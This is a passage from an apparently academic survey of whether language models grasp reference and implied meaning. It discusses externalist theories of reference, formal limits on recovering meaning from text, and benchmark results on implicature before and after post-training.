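This works better for "quark" than for "coconut". Someone might know every conclusion that follows from "this is a coconut" and still be unable to pick one out of a pile of fruit. There is also an old argument that inferences don't determine what a word refers to. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences from "water", but the word would have referred to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth.

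*Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey of researchers working on language technology in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Do a model's words refer to anything?

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use Putnam's argument in the models' favour. If something outside the speaker's head fixes what "water" refers to, then a model's isolation may not matter. Their main example is Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The sentence is false, because Gödel proved that result. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano. His word "Peano" must therefore refer to Peano, even though Luke has never met him and has only one substantive belief about him, which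 is wrong. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be saying anything about anyone.

According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back, from speaker to speaker, to Peano himself. Philosophers call this view externalism. A model's training text comes from that community too, so its strings have the same history. Whether the model's words refer then depends on whether it counts as a member of the community, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. They suggest that isolation doesn't prevent reference, using the example of Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and has learned to converse through it. Most people would say that Izzy can refer to Peano.

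The example also shows that reference requires little knowledge. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, so even if a model's words do refer, the model may understand them very poorly. Izzy has a human brain, and readers may credit him with understanding for that reason, so his case is less helpful than it seems.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history alone cannot fix its reference. Every sample of water that people ever named also contained oxygen, so the history of the word connects it to oxygen just as much as to H₂O, but "water" doesn't mean oxygen. This is a good objection to the idea that history is enough to fix reference, but a model would only have to pass on a word whose reference people have already settled.

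Even passing a word on may require an intention that models lack. Saul Kripke, whose work Mandelkern and Linzen rely on, thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Ostertag and *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) both stress this condition. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that such an intention may be necessary but think it could be as slight and implicit as a small child's. Whether a language model can have even that is a question about minds that the tests of grammar and comprehension don't settle.

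In *On the referential capacity of language models*, a rejoinder posted in 2024 and published in a journal in 2026, Baggio and Murphy object that the examples are too narrow. Chains of use may work for "Peano" and "water", but it is hard to say what object the chain for "democracy" or "love" would lead back to. "Here" and "us" depend on where the speaker is and whom the speaker has in mind, and a model has no location and, in their view, no intentions. They also reject externalism in general. On their account, people refer to things through concepts in their minds, and words alone refer to nothing, whether a person or a machine produced them.

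Yet Baggio and Murphy want to be able to say that a chatbot's biography of Peano contains errors. If the text had no meaning until somebody interpreted it, its truth would depend on the interpreter. They therefore suggest that although the model refers to nothing, its text can be about Peano or electrons, in that it has the subject matter it would have if a person had written it. Externalists disagree with them about what reference is, but both sides would mark the same sentences in the biography as false.

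Giving a model a camera may not resolve the matter either, because the model might learn only patterns among pixels. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that images and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. In their view, reference depends on whether training selected the model's internal states because they carry information that guides successful behaviour.

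### A proof about computer programs

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the exchange about unit tests. In its setup, a learner can look up whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and the result is always correct. This is a generous stand-in for unlimited text in which people mostly tell the truth. The learner uses the results to build a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't look anything up, must then use the representations to decide whether two expressions are equal in a context.

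The learner can always succeed when every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. It checks all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, until it finds one with the same value as the expression, and uses that string's position in the list as the expression's representation. "2+6" and "4+4" get the same representation because the search stops at "8" for both.

Success is no longer guaranteed when an expression's value can change with its context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of small programs that print whether a visible number n is less than a hidden number k, where k may be infinite. Suppose the learner has asked about various values of n up to 1,000, and the answer was "true" each time. Then k could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001. These two values of k give different results when n is 1,001, and the learner's representation cannot reflect the difference.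 However many questions the learner asks, the same problem remains for larger values of n.

The proof is sound, but it requires perfect answers for every number, however large. Merrill and colleagues note that if the numbers have an upper limit, the learner can find k by repeatedly halving the range. With a limit of one million, that takes about 20 questions. Seeing and hearing would help only if they happened to reveal k. The theorem therefore shows that true statements about equality do not always determine a language's meaning, but it does not show that a learner needs to perceive the world. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they think a similar result probably holds there, because words like "that" depend on the situation as well as on other words.

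### How much the words leave open

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) relates the octopus argument to the distinction between what words mean and what a speaker means by them. A model might know what the words mean but have too little information to work out what the speaker meant. In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) calculate how often anyone could recover the speaker's meaning from the words alone.

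They use three variables. M is the meaning the speaker intends, U is the utterance, and C is the context, which includes everything apart from the current utterance: who is speaking, what they can see, and what they have already said. The uncertainty about M that remains once someone knows U is the conditional entropy H(M|U), measured in bits. Two equally likely meanings leave one bit of uncertainty, and four leave two. This uncertainty has two parts:

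H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

H(M|U,C) is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the context, and I(M;C|U) is the information the context adds to the words. Suppose that people say "I'm driving" half the time to decline a drink and half the time to cut short a phone call. The words alone leave one bit of uncertainty. Someone who can see the host holding a bottle has none, so here the equation is 1 = 0 + 1.

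To turn uncertainty into a limit on correct guesses, Cheng and Cotterell use a result called Fano's inequality. Say there are n possible meanings, and a system that sees only the words guesses wrong with probability q. How much information would someone who knows the guess still need in order to know the meaning? They would first need to hear whether the guess was right, which takes at most

H₂(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

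bits on average. If it was wrong, they would also need to hear which of the other n − 1 meanings was correct, which takes at most log₂(n − 1) bits. This happens with probability q. The guess comes from the words, so it can't contain more information about the meaning than the words do, and the uncertainty that remains after the guess is at least H(M|U). Therefore

H(M|U) ≤ H₂(q) + q · log₂(n − 1)

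With 12 possible meanings and an uncertainty of 0.5 bits, an error rate of 5 percent makes the right-hand side 0.29 + 0.17 = 0.46 (using log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46), which is below the required 0.5. The right-hand side reaches 0.5 at an error rate of about 5.5 percent. No system can have a lower error rate, so at most about 94.5 percent of guesses can be correct. More training data or a larger network cannot raise this limit, because it holds however the system makes its guess.

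Continuous meanings such as colours need an extra step, because nobody can expect a guess to match a shade exactly. Cheng and Cotterell count a guess as correct if it lies within a distance ε of the true colour. They choose points in the colour space that are at least 2ε apart and replace each colour with the nearest point. This leaves a finite number of possible meanings, and they apply Fano's inequality to these points.

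Their proof assumes that a guess within ε of the true colour always has the same nearest mark as that colour, which is not generally true. For example, if two marks lie on a line at 0 and 2 and ε is 1, a true value of 0.9 and a guess of 1.1 are well within ε of each other but have different nearest marks. For meanings near the border between two marks, the stated ceiling can therefore be too low. A looser ceiling that allows for neighbouring marks would still hold, and the problem does not affect the theorem for finite sets of meanings.

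### Invented languages, Mandarin subtitles and colour chips

Cheng and Cotterell first built six artificial languages with ten meanings, ten contexts and 15 one-symbol utterances. Ten of the symbols each always have the same meaning. Each of the other five could have any of the ten meanings, and only someone who knows the context can tell which. The languages differ in how often speakers use the ten unambiguous symbols. A small network that saw only the symbols stayed below the ceiling in every language.

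It had to, since the ceiling is a theorem, so the experiment illustrates the result more than it tests it. These languages are also simple enough to work out exactly how well the best possible guesser would do:

| How often the symbol is clear | H(M\|U) | Best possible score | Ceiling from Fano's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.32 bits | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 2.66 bits | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 40% | 1.99 bits | 0.46 | 0.66 |
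| 60% | 1.33 bits | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 80% | 0.66 bits | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 100% | 0 bits | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the middle of the range, the ceiling is well above what any guesser could achieve, because it depends only on the average uncertainty and these languages mix perfectly clear utterances with hopelessly ambiguous ones. A model that falls short of the ceiling may therefore already be doing as well as possible.

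The next experiment used real language. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the listener can tell whom they mean. After dinner, for instance, someone can ask "Have chewing gum?" instead of "Do you have chewing gum?" Cheng and Cotterell took 904,996 television subtitles that each had exactly one pronoun, spoken or dropped, and treated the pronoun as the meaning to recover. The pronoun was one of 12, and speakers had dropped it in 20.3 percent of the subtitles.

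The researchers fed a random sample of 50,000 subtitles, one at a time, to six models and trained a small network to predict the pronoun from each model's internal states. Their baseline was a rule that copies the pronoun if it is there and otherwise guesses "I". The rule scored 0.85, and the models did not do much better. Cheng and Cotterell give the ceiling as 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another.

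They appear to have calculated the ceiling from the pronoun slot alone, since they count only 13 possible forms: the 12 pronouns and the gap. But the models read the whole subtitle. A question about chewing gum is more likely to be about "you" than "I", so the other words could reduce the uncertainty and raise the true ceiling.

A ceiling of 0.93 or 0.94 is too high for a system that sees only the slot. Almost all the uncertainty is in the subtitles with a dropped pronoun, where it would average between 2.6 and 3 bits. Applying Fano's inequality to those subtitles separately lowers the overall ceiling to between 0.88 and 0.90. The models' scores are close to this lower ceiling, so they seem to have gained little from the rest of the sentence. Either the rest of a short subtitle contains little information about who is involved, or models of this size don't use it.

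The colour experiment used a game that Will Monroe and colleagues had run with pairs of people. Both players saw the same three colour chips, and one described a target chip, for example as "Darkish red", so that the other could click on it. Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly. They tested how closely a network could reconstruct the target colour from a model's internal states for the description, without access to the chips. For an ε of 0.2, in a colour space scaled from 0 to 1 in each dimension, they put the ceiling at 0.70, and all six models scored below it.

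That figure is an estimate, because there are too many possible descriptions to count how often each goes with each colour. The researchers instead estimated the uncertainty from how well a classifier could predict the colour from the models' internal states. A better model might find more information in the same words. The task is also much harder than the one the players had. A listener who hears "Darkish red" only has to choose one of three chips, while the network has to place the colour in a three-dimensional space, which a person would also find difficult without the chips.

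### Whose limit is it?

The ceiling applies to anyone who sees only the utterance. A native Mandarin speaker who read one subtitle without any context would be just as uncertain about the missing pronoun. Cheng and Cotterell did not test people in this condition, so their experiments do not show that models are worse than people at recovering what a speaker meant. Cheng and Cotterell assume that viewers understand the pronouns easily, but viewers can see the actors and have heard the earlier lines.

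The comparison between models supports this reading. Three of the six had trained on images as well as text, and two of those had also had instruction tuning. If text-only training were the problem, these three should have had an advantage, but they did not do considerably better on the pronouns. None of the six had access to the scene in which the person was speaking.

Language models also rarely see an utterance on its own. In pretraining they read whole articles, stories and conversations, and by Cheng and Cotterell's definition, earlier conversation is part of the context. If T is the preceding text and X is everything else in the context, the same equation becomes

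H(M|U,T) = H(M|U,T,X) + I(M;X|U,T)

On average, preceding text never increases uncertainty about what a speaker meant, so H(M|U,T) ≤ H(M|U). If a story mentions that Ann turned to Ben after dinner and asked "Have chewing gum?", a reader knows that the missing "you" is Ben. Television dialogue is an unfavourable case because its writers rely on the picture to supply what the words omit. Novelists and journalists know that their readers can't see the scene, so they describe it. A text-only model is limited by I(M;X|U,T), the information that the rest of the situation adds about the meaning once the model has read the utterance and everything before it. Cheng and Cotterell did not measure this, though they suggest that future work could derive limits for models that see more context.

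In their title, they claim a limit on learning a language, and they connect it to their theorems by remarking that a system cannot learn what it cannot represent. But someone can know Mandarin perfectly and still fail to identify a dropped pronoun. Knowing the language includes knowing that speakers may leave the pronoun out, which pronouns are possible, and which are likely in a question. A learner can acquire all of that from many utterances without being certain about any single one. The theorem for finite sets of meanings is good evidence that an isolated sentence does not fully determine what its speaker meant, as linguists who study pragmatics have said for decades. The theorem gives no reason to think that pretraining on long texts leaves a model unable to use context when the text provides it.

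The models in these experiments had between 2 billion and 14 billion parameters. Cheng and Cotterell think that larger ones might get closer to the ceilings. Size could help with the colours and with subtitles that contain useful clues, but no model, however large, can identify who is on the screen from subtitles without such clues.

### Colour, place and touch

Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, argue that people describe so many objects and processes in writing that we can expect a model to recover some knowledge of them. The colour experiment fits this argument only loosely, because researchers trained the final network on measured colours. The network learned which part of the colour space "red" belongs to from those measurements, not from text. The language model only had to represent the descriptions in a way that made their connection to the colours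 easy to learn.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark did something similar with geography in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave Llama 2 base models the names of places around the world and trained a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal states. The probe worked on places it had not been trained on. The models were trained only on text, but text contains clues about which cities share a country, a coast or a railway line, and learning to predict such text seems to have given the models a rough layout of the world. As with the colours, the researchers had to supply real coordinates for some places to read off the others.

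This is the kind of knowledge we would expect on an inferential-role view. A text predictor can learn that Lisbon is closer to Madrid than to Warsaw, and that orange is closer to red than to blue, because these are relations among things people write about. Bender and Koller could reply that the octopus might learn all of this and still not know which colour is red. But once someone has identified a few of the cities or colours, these relations help to identify the rest, so a model that has learned them well has much less left to learn than the octopus story suggests.

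Text seems to convey bodily experience less well. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and chatbots rate about 4,400 words. They rated properties such as how pleasant or concrete a word is, and also how much people experience the thing through senses such as sight, touch and smell, or by using their hands, feet or other parts of the body. The chatbots agreed with people most on the properties that involve neither the senses nor movement, less on the senses, and least on movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual properties.

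These chatbots were post-trained and had to answer with numerical ratings, so the study doesn't measure exactly what pretraining taught them. But a general difficulty with giving ratings wouldn't explain why movement came out worst of all the properties. A more likely reason is that people rarely write down how their hands and feet move when they pick up a cup or climb a stair, because readers already know.

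## Implied answers: what pretraining gives and what later training adds

When someone asks "Are you coming tonight?" and gets the reply "I have to work", the answer is no, but the speaker only implies it. Linguists call a meaning implied in this way an implicature. Even a hearer who knows what every word in the reply means has to infer why the speaker mentioned work.

### From "I have to work" to "no"

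The usual explanation comes from Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that people treat conversation as cooperative and expect each other to follow four maxims. Under the maxim of Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs and no more. Under Quality, they should not say what they believe to be false or lack good evidence for. Relation requires them to be relevant, and Manner to be clear, brief and orderly. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who answers a question about lunch with "I had something edible", which is true and grammatical but breaks the maxim of Quantity.

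The reply about work seems to break the maxim of Relation, since the question was about tonight's plans. A hearer who assumes that the speaker is still cooperating looks for a connection, realises that people can't usually be at work and at a party at the same time, and concludes that the speaker isn't coming. The speaker can still take back the refusal without contradiction by saying "I have to work, but I'll come afterwards." A speaker can't take back an entailment this way, so "Ann praised Ben, but nobody praised him" is a contradiction.

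Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, objects that Grice's account rests on assumptions about human beings that don't suit a system built to predict text, and recommends probabilistic accounts instead. In the simplest of these, the hearer compares how likely the reply would be under each possible answer:

P(no | reply) / P(yes | reply) = [P(reply | no) / P(reply | yes)] × [P(no) / P(yes)]

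Suppose that one in ten people who can't come would say "I have to work", compared with one in 200 of those who can, and that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. The odds that the reply means "no" are then (1/10) ÷ (1/200) = 20 to 1. Learning these odds can help a model predict the next token during pretraining, because conversations go on differently after a refusal. The friend who made the invitation is more likely to write "Maybe next time" than "See you at eight".

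### Six hundred indirect answers

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested how well models make such inferences, using 600 short exchanges from an existing collection, each with a reply that implies yes or no. In one, Esther invites Juan to a party on Friday and he says he has to work. The researchers put each exchange into a sentence ending in "which means yes" or "which means no", and counted a model as right if it gave the correct version the higher probability. They averaged the results over six wordings. They had no access to probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they scored those models' written answers.

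Five people judged each exchange, and the average person got 86.2 percent right. The table gives the models' scores in percent. For the last column, the five examples in the prompt also included written reasoning, and the model wrote out its own reasoning before answering.

| Model | Training after pretraining | No examples | Five examples | Five examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175B | None | 57.7 | 68.7 | – |
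| OPT, 13B | None | 61.0 | 67.4 | – |
| Cohere, 52B | None | 58.5 | 65.1 | – |
| BlenderBot, 2.7B | Conversations | 53.4 | 53.3 | – |
| Flan-T5, 11B | One instruction per dataset | 60.8 | 61.7 | – |
| Cohere-command, 52B | A new instruction for each example | 60.2 | 75.4 | 75.3 |
| text-davinci-001 | A new instruction for each example | 72.3 | 74.5 | 67.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | A new instruction for each example | 71.2 | 79.7 | 83.6 |
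| ChatGPT | A new instruction for each example | 72.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| GPT-4 | A new instruction for each example | 81.8 | 82.0 | 86.5 |

Ruis and colleagues concluded that pretraining alone had not yet produced pragmatic understanding, and that varied instructions probably made the difference. They say they can't be certain, because OpenAI had not published how it trained its models. OpenAI says that several of these models had also learned from human feedback. Flan-T5, which was trained with one instruction per dataset, was also much smaller than the Cohere models.

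The cleanest comparison is between the two Cohere models, which according to Ruis and colleagues differ only in instruction tuning. Without examples, the tuned model scored less than two points higher. A single example in the prompt raised its score to 72.8 percent, while the base model reached 63.0. One example is too little to teach pragmatics, so the researchers suspected that it mainly showed the model what kind of answer to give. When they tested this by giving Cohere-command and text-davinci-001 examples labelled "yes" or "no" at random, accuracy did not fall. The tuned Cohere model could therefore already interpret many of the replies it got wrong without an example.

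Base models may have had the same problem. The scoring depends on which of two words is more probable, so a model that strongly favours one of them will look incompetent even if it responds to the implied meaning. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and "no" 0.3 after a refusal, and 0.6 and 0.1 after an acceptance (these numbers are invented). It chooses "yes" both times and scores 50 percent, although its odds of "yes" rise from 1.3 to 6. Something like this seems to have happened with BlenderBot, which scored about 53 percent under every wording, and with T0, which scored 47 percent with five examples. Two models would get this pair of scores if one always answered "yes" and the other always answered "no".

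Written reasoning brought GPT-4 up to the average person's score but made text-davinci-001 worse, and it did not help the two kinds of base model the researchers tried. In one example, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and hears "You can't rely on it", which implies that there is one. GPT-4 got this wrong under all six wordings when it answered directly, but right under five of the six when it reasoned first.

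Some implicatures need more knowledge of the situation than others. Replying "Some" to "You know all these people?" implies "not all" in almost any conversation, but "I've gotta get up early" means "no" only if the question was something like an invitation to stay for a drink. People did worse on the second kind of reply, as did most models when given few or no examples.

### Newer models on old and new questions

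Newer base models have done better than GPT-3 on the same test. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that, without examples, OLMo 2 scored 71.7 percent with 7 billion parameters and 75.5 with 32 billion. A Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 63.8, six points more than GPT-3, which has almost 300 times as many. Ruis and colleagues had calculated that GPT-3 would need 642 billion parameters to match people if scores kept rising linearly with size. That calculation evidently underestimated the effect of better pretraining data.

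Newer models may have improved partly because they trained on the test. The original exchanges have been public since 2020, and Ruis and colleagues put their test online with the answers. Some newer base models, such as Olmo 3, have also seen instructions with answers, so we can't tell from their scores what they would have learned from ordinary text alone. Web pages collected since 2022 probably contain chatbot conversations, which would make the comparison harder even when developers add no instructions themselves.

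Post-trained models of moderate size now come close to people on these items. *PragReST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.3 percent for Qwen3-8B and 82.7 percent for Qwen3-14B. Both models write out reasoning before they answer, which helps some models much more than others. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested each model with and without such reasoning on a set of Ruis's items. Reasoning raised the score of one model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 26 points. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5 each gained about 6 points, too little to distinguish from no change. But on another collection of indirect answers, Qwen3-8B gained 17.5 points.

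Implied meanings seem harder for models to recognize in spontaneous speech. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether interpretations of 144 exchanges from earlier test collections and 50 from recorded conversations were true or false. In one recording, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which suggests that the family plays golf near home. GPT-5.4, with reasoning, accepted 81 percent of the intended interpretations in the test exchanges but only 44 percent in the recordings. People accepted 91 and 78 percent.

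The right answer was always "true", though, so the test rewards any model that tends to say "true". Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters matched the human score of 78 percent on the recordings, while the 32-billion-parameter version scored 48 percent. The smaller model is unlikely to have understood the conversations better. The smallest Qwen3 chose "false" every time and scored zero. The standard for people was also easier to meet. They rated how likely each interpretation was, and Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues counted it as accepted if the ratings were above the raters' own averages. Half of the items each person saw included a follow-up remark that withdrew the implicature, which lowered those averages. The models' scores had no similar correction for reluctance to say "true". The gap on recorded speech may be real, but the scores of 44 and 78 percent probably exaggerate it.

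Recent chatbots did well on a more practical task. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested them on instructions that left something out. Given no examples, a GPT model filled the gap as the speaker intended 98 percent of the time, a Claude model 92 percent, and a Gemini model 89 percent.

### The same model at successive stages

Comparing GPT-3 with ChatGPT doesn't isolate the effect of later training, because OpenAI changed many things between them. A few developers publish a version of a model after each stage of training, so researchers can follow a single model from pretraining onwards. Yu and colleagues did this with a task that gave the model two replies to the same question. The model had to explain what the speaker intended by one reply and when someone might prefer it to the other. For example, if a colleague asks "Are you going to the gym?", two ways to say yes are "Yes,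 I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" and the joking "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?"

The test has 1,300 items, made from 650 pairs of replies. GPT-4o wrote the replies and the reference explanations, and three of the researchers checked them. GPT-4.1 then gave explanations from 22 models a score out of ten. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, and preference-trained models generally scored 8 or more. In direct comparisons for OLMo 2 7B, GPT-4.1 preferred the instruction-tuned model to the base model 73 percent of the time, and the preference-trained model to the instruction-tuned one 80 percent of the time. For the 32-billion-parameter version, however, it preferred the base model to the instruction-tuned one in 57 percent of comparisons.

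Kou and colleagues used Ruis's yes-or-no items instead. They gave every version the same prompt with four examples and compared the probabilities of the answers, without letting the model reason first. The table gives the percentage correct. Tülu 3 is a post-trained version of Llama 3.1, but they did not include the Llama 3.1 base model.

| Stage | OLMo 2 7B | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
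| Base model | 69.8 | 67.0 | – |
| After imitating good answers | 73.3 | 76.8 | 76.5 |
| After preference training | 70.5 | 75.1 | 73.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 70.5 | 74.7 | 75.8 |

Repeated runs varied by up to 4 points, so most of the small differences could be noise. The rise of almost ten points in Olmo 3 is harder to explain that way, and it came from training the model to imitate worked answers. Kou and colleagues also tested versions of Olmo 3 that were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Training on mathematics left the score at 67.7, and the best of the other versions reached only 70.5.

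The two tests give different results for preference training. GPT-4.1 rated OLMo 2 7B's explanations much higher after preference training, but OLMo got no better at deciding whether a reply meant yes or no. Tülu 3 shows the same contrast. A likely reason is that preference training teaches a model to write fuller and better organised explanations, which a judge will reward even if the model already understood the joke. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's grades agreed fairly well with those of trained human raters, but people also prefer well-written explanations. Preference training may also improve a finer sense of tone that a yes-or-no question can't measure.

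### Grice's maxims after 100 million words

Base models with billions of parameters are trained on far more conversation than anyone hears. The BabyLM models are trained on an amount of text closer to what a child hears, so they offer a better test of what a modest amount of language can teach. Askari and colleagues adapted a 1996 test in which children heard two puppets answer a question and had to pick the one with the silly answer. They had GPT-4 write more items in the same style and corrected them by hand, for a total of 2,250. They counted a model as correct if it assigned the sensible answer a higher average log probability per token than the silly one.

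The table shows two small GPT-2 networks and OLMo-1B, a larger base model trained on 3 trillion tokens. All three learned only to predict the next token. Grice also mentioned politeness, but not as one of his four maxims.

| Maxim | Question and silly answer | GPT-2, 10M words | GPT-2, 100M words | OLMo-1B | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say enough | How do you prefer your tea? In a cup. | 59% | 60% | 76% | 58% |
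| Don't say too much | Who is your best friend? Peter. He wears clothes. | 59% | 68% | 83% | 78% |
| Be truthful | Where do you live? On the moon. | 61% | 76% | 83% | 100% |
| Be relevant | What games do you know? I know your name. | 66% | 72% | 84% | 100% |
| Be polite | Do you like my dress? I hate it. | 80% | 76% | 67% | 93% |
| All | | 65% | 70% | 79% | 86% |

Training on more text improved the scores on everything except politeness, where they fell. People on the web often write that they hate things, so a good predictor of web text shouldn't give "I hate it" a very low probability. A child who picks out the rude puppet is judging how people should speak, but the model's probabilities reflect what people actually write. This difference also affects the other rows to some extent, since "in a cup" is a common phrase whether or not it answers the question.

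The children's scores come from only eight participants aged about six or seven, who each heard five questions per maxim. Their 58 percent for "say enough" rests on 40 answers, so OLMo-1B's higher score is weak evidence that it outdoes children on that maxim. The children's perfect scores for truth and relevance are more convincing, and no model came close to them. The items also test something narrower than implicature. A hearer must expect relevant answers to notice that "I have to work" is an odd reply, and must then infer from the oddity that the speaker is refusing. After 100 million words, the small networks had only partly learned the first step.

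### Does later training teach or elicit?

Tuned models beat their base versions on implied answers in most of these comparisons. Later training might have taught them pragmatics, since its examples of helpful conversation are full of requests that people don't spell out, and a model has to learn what people mean to answer them well. Alternatively, the base model might already have learned to interpret indirect replies, and later training only made it use this knowledge when someone asks a question. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, traces the second idea to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a 2023 proposal that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining and later learns mainly a format and a style.

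Several results favour the view that later training elicits an ability the model already has. The examples with random labels helped Cohere-command as much as correctly labelled ones, so they can't have taught it which replies mean yes. Changing the prompt can also have a large effect without further training. In *DRInQ* (2026), a test of implicature in varied contexts, instructions on how to reason raised the score of OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano from 41 to 73 percent and that of GPT-5-mini from 71 to 81, but hardly helped larger models. The researchers wrote some of these instructions to counter mistakes they had already seen, so part of the gain may come from hints tailored to this test.

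Park and colleagues had Qwen3-14B generate its own practice situations with implied meanings, discard the poorer half, and train on its own reasoning about what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else. Its score on Ruis's items rose from 82.7 to 86.5 percent without human labels or help from a stronger model, so the information about what the replies meant must have come largely from the model itself. A method that brings in outside knowledge did not help the smaller Qwen3-8B. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Shengguang Wu and colleagues in which preference training on such material worked better than imitation. But when Park and colleagues tried a version of it with human-labelled questions about social situations, the score went from 80.3 to 80.0.

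All these models had already had post-training when the experiments began, so the results show that a chatbot can have abilities that its answers don't show, but only suggest the same about a base model. The rise in Olmo 3's score is also hard to explain if later training only elicits abilities the base model already has. The base model was given the same four examples as the tuned version and still scored almost ten points lower, so not knowing the format can't easily explain the whole difference. Training the model to imitate reasoning texts may have taught it something about conversation, or may have corrected a preference for one answer that four examples were too few to remove.

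The internal states of a base model could help to decide this. Laubrock tested models on statements containing "not". Several base models answered poorly when asked whether the statements were true, but a simple classifier could identify the true ones almost perfectly from the internal states of every model. Post-training fixed the answers. In the same study, classifiers could also tell whether a person or an AI had written a text, but post-training made the models' own answers to that question worse on average. A change in a model's answers after post-training therefore doesn't prove that the model gained or lost knowledge.

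For implied answers, researchers could train a classifier on the base model's internal states at the end of each exchange and test it on new exchanges. If it separated "yes" from "no" as well before post-training as after, that would favour the view that post-training elicits an ability the model already has. Because a classifier could rely on words such as "unfortunately" or "sure", the same reply should sometimes mean yes and sometimes no. For example, "I have to work" means no after "Are you coming tonight?" but yes after "Are you getting up early tomorrow?" A simpler check would be to use a separate set of items to choose each model's best cut-off between "yes" and "no". If that removed most of the gap between the base and tuned models, the tuning had mainly corrected a bias towards one answer.

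Neither check shows what in the later training made the difference. To find out, researchers would have to fine-tune copies of one base model on different sets of instructions, some with indirect replies and some with as few as possible. Other researchers used a similar method when they removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus to see whether models could still learn the construction. Lupyan's preliminary experiment on grammaticality judgments also had a similar design. If instructions about recipes and arithmetic improved a model's understanding of "I have to work" as much as instructions full of hints and excuses did, it would be hard to argue that the later training had taught the model what the reply meant.

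## Irony, indirect requests and "some": comparing patterns of error

Researchers can check whether models and people make the same kinds of mistakes by asking questions with several wrong answers, if each wrong answer matches a different mistake. A yes-or-no question about a reply like "I have to work" can show that a model missed the speaker's meaning, but not what kind of mistake it made.

### Stories with several wrong answers

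*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) used a collection of such questions, later known as PragMega, with 20 to 40 items for each of seven phenomena. In one story, two children are fighting in the back of a car and their father says "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The right answer is that he doesn't want to listen to them arguing, and the literal answer is that he enjoys it. A third answer, that the air conditioning is nice and cool, follows a loose association, and a fourth, about his wife's birthday, is unrelated to the story.

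The researchers compared seven models with 374 people who answered the same questions. The three smallest models did no better than chance, while the three largest beat chance on nearly every task and came close to human accuracy on some. Models did worst on humour, irony and replies that break one of Grice's maxims. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 picked the right punchline for a joke only 55 percent of the time.

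These results are out of date, and they never showed much about pretraining, because the only base model tested was the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. A model that small has trouble choosing a numbered answer from a list, regardless of how well it handles irony.

### Why shared mistakes are better evidence

A model and a person can get the same score but miss different items. If each gets 80 percent of the items right and their errors are independent, both will be right on 64 percent and both wrong on 4 percent, so they will agree on 68 percent. If they agree much more often than that, the same items must be hard for both. Hu and colleagues found evidence of this in the larger models, which tended to give the right answer a higher probability on items that more people got right, mainly for indirect requests, irony, broken maxims and metaphors.

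Wrong answers are informative too. A listener who understands the words but misses the irony will think the father is enjoying himself. A system that only matches related words might choose the answer about the air conditioning. When they were wrong, both people and text-davinci-002 mostly chose the literal answer, though the model chose literal answers more often. The model's errors therefore don't look like failures to understand the sentence.

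But a literal answer usually repeats much of what the speaker said, so a model can also choose it by matching words. Hu and colleagues also tested the models, but not people, with the words of each story in random order and the question and answers intact. The best models still did reasonably well on most tasks, though not on metaphor. They can't have been following the story in the usual sense, so individual words may also explain some of their success on the normal items.

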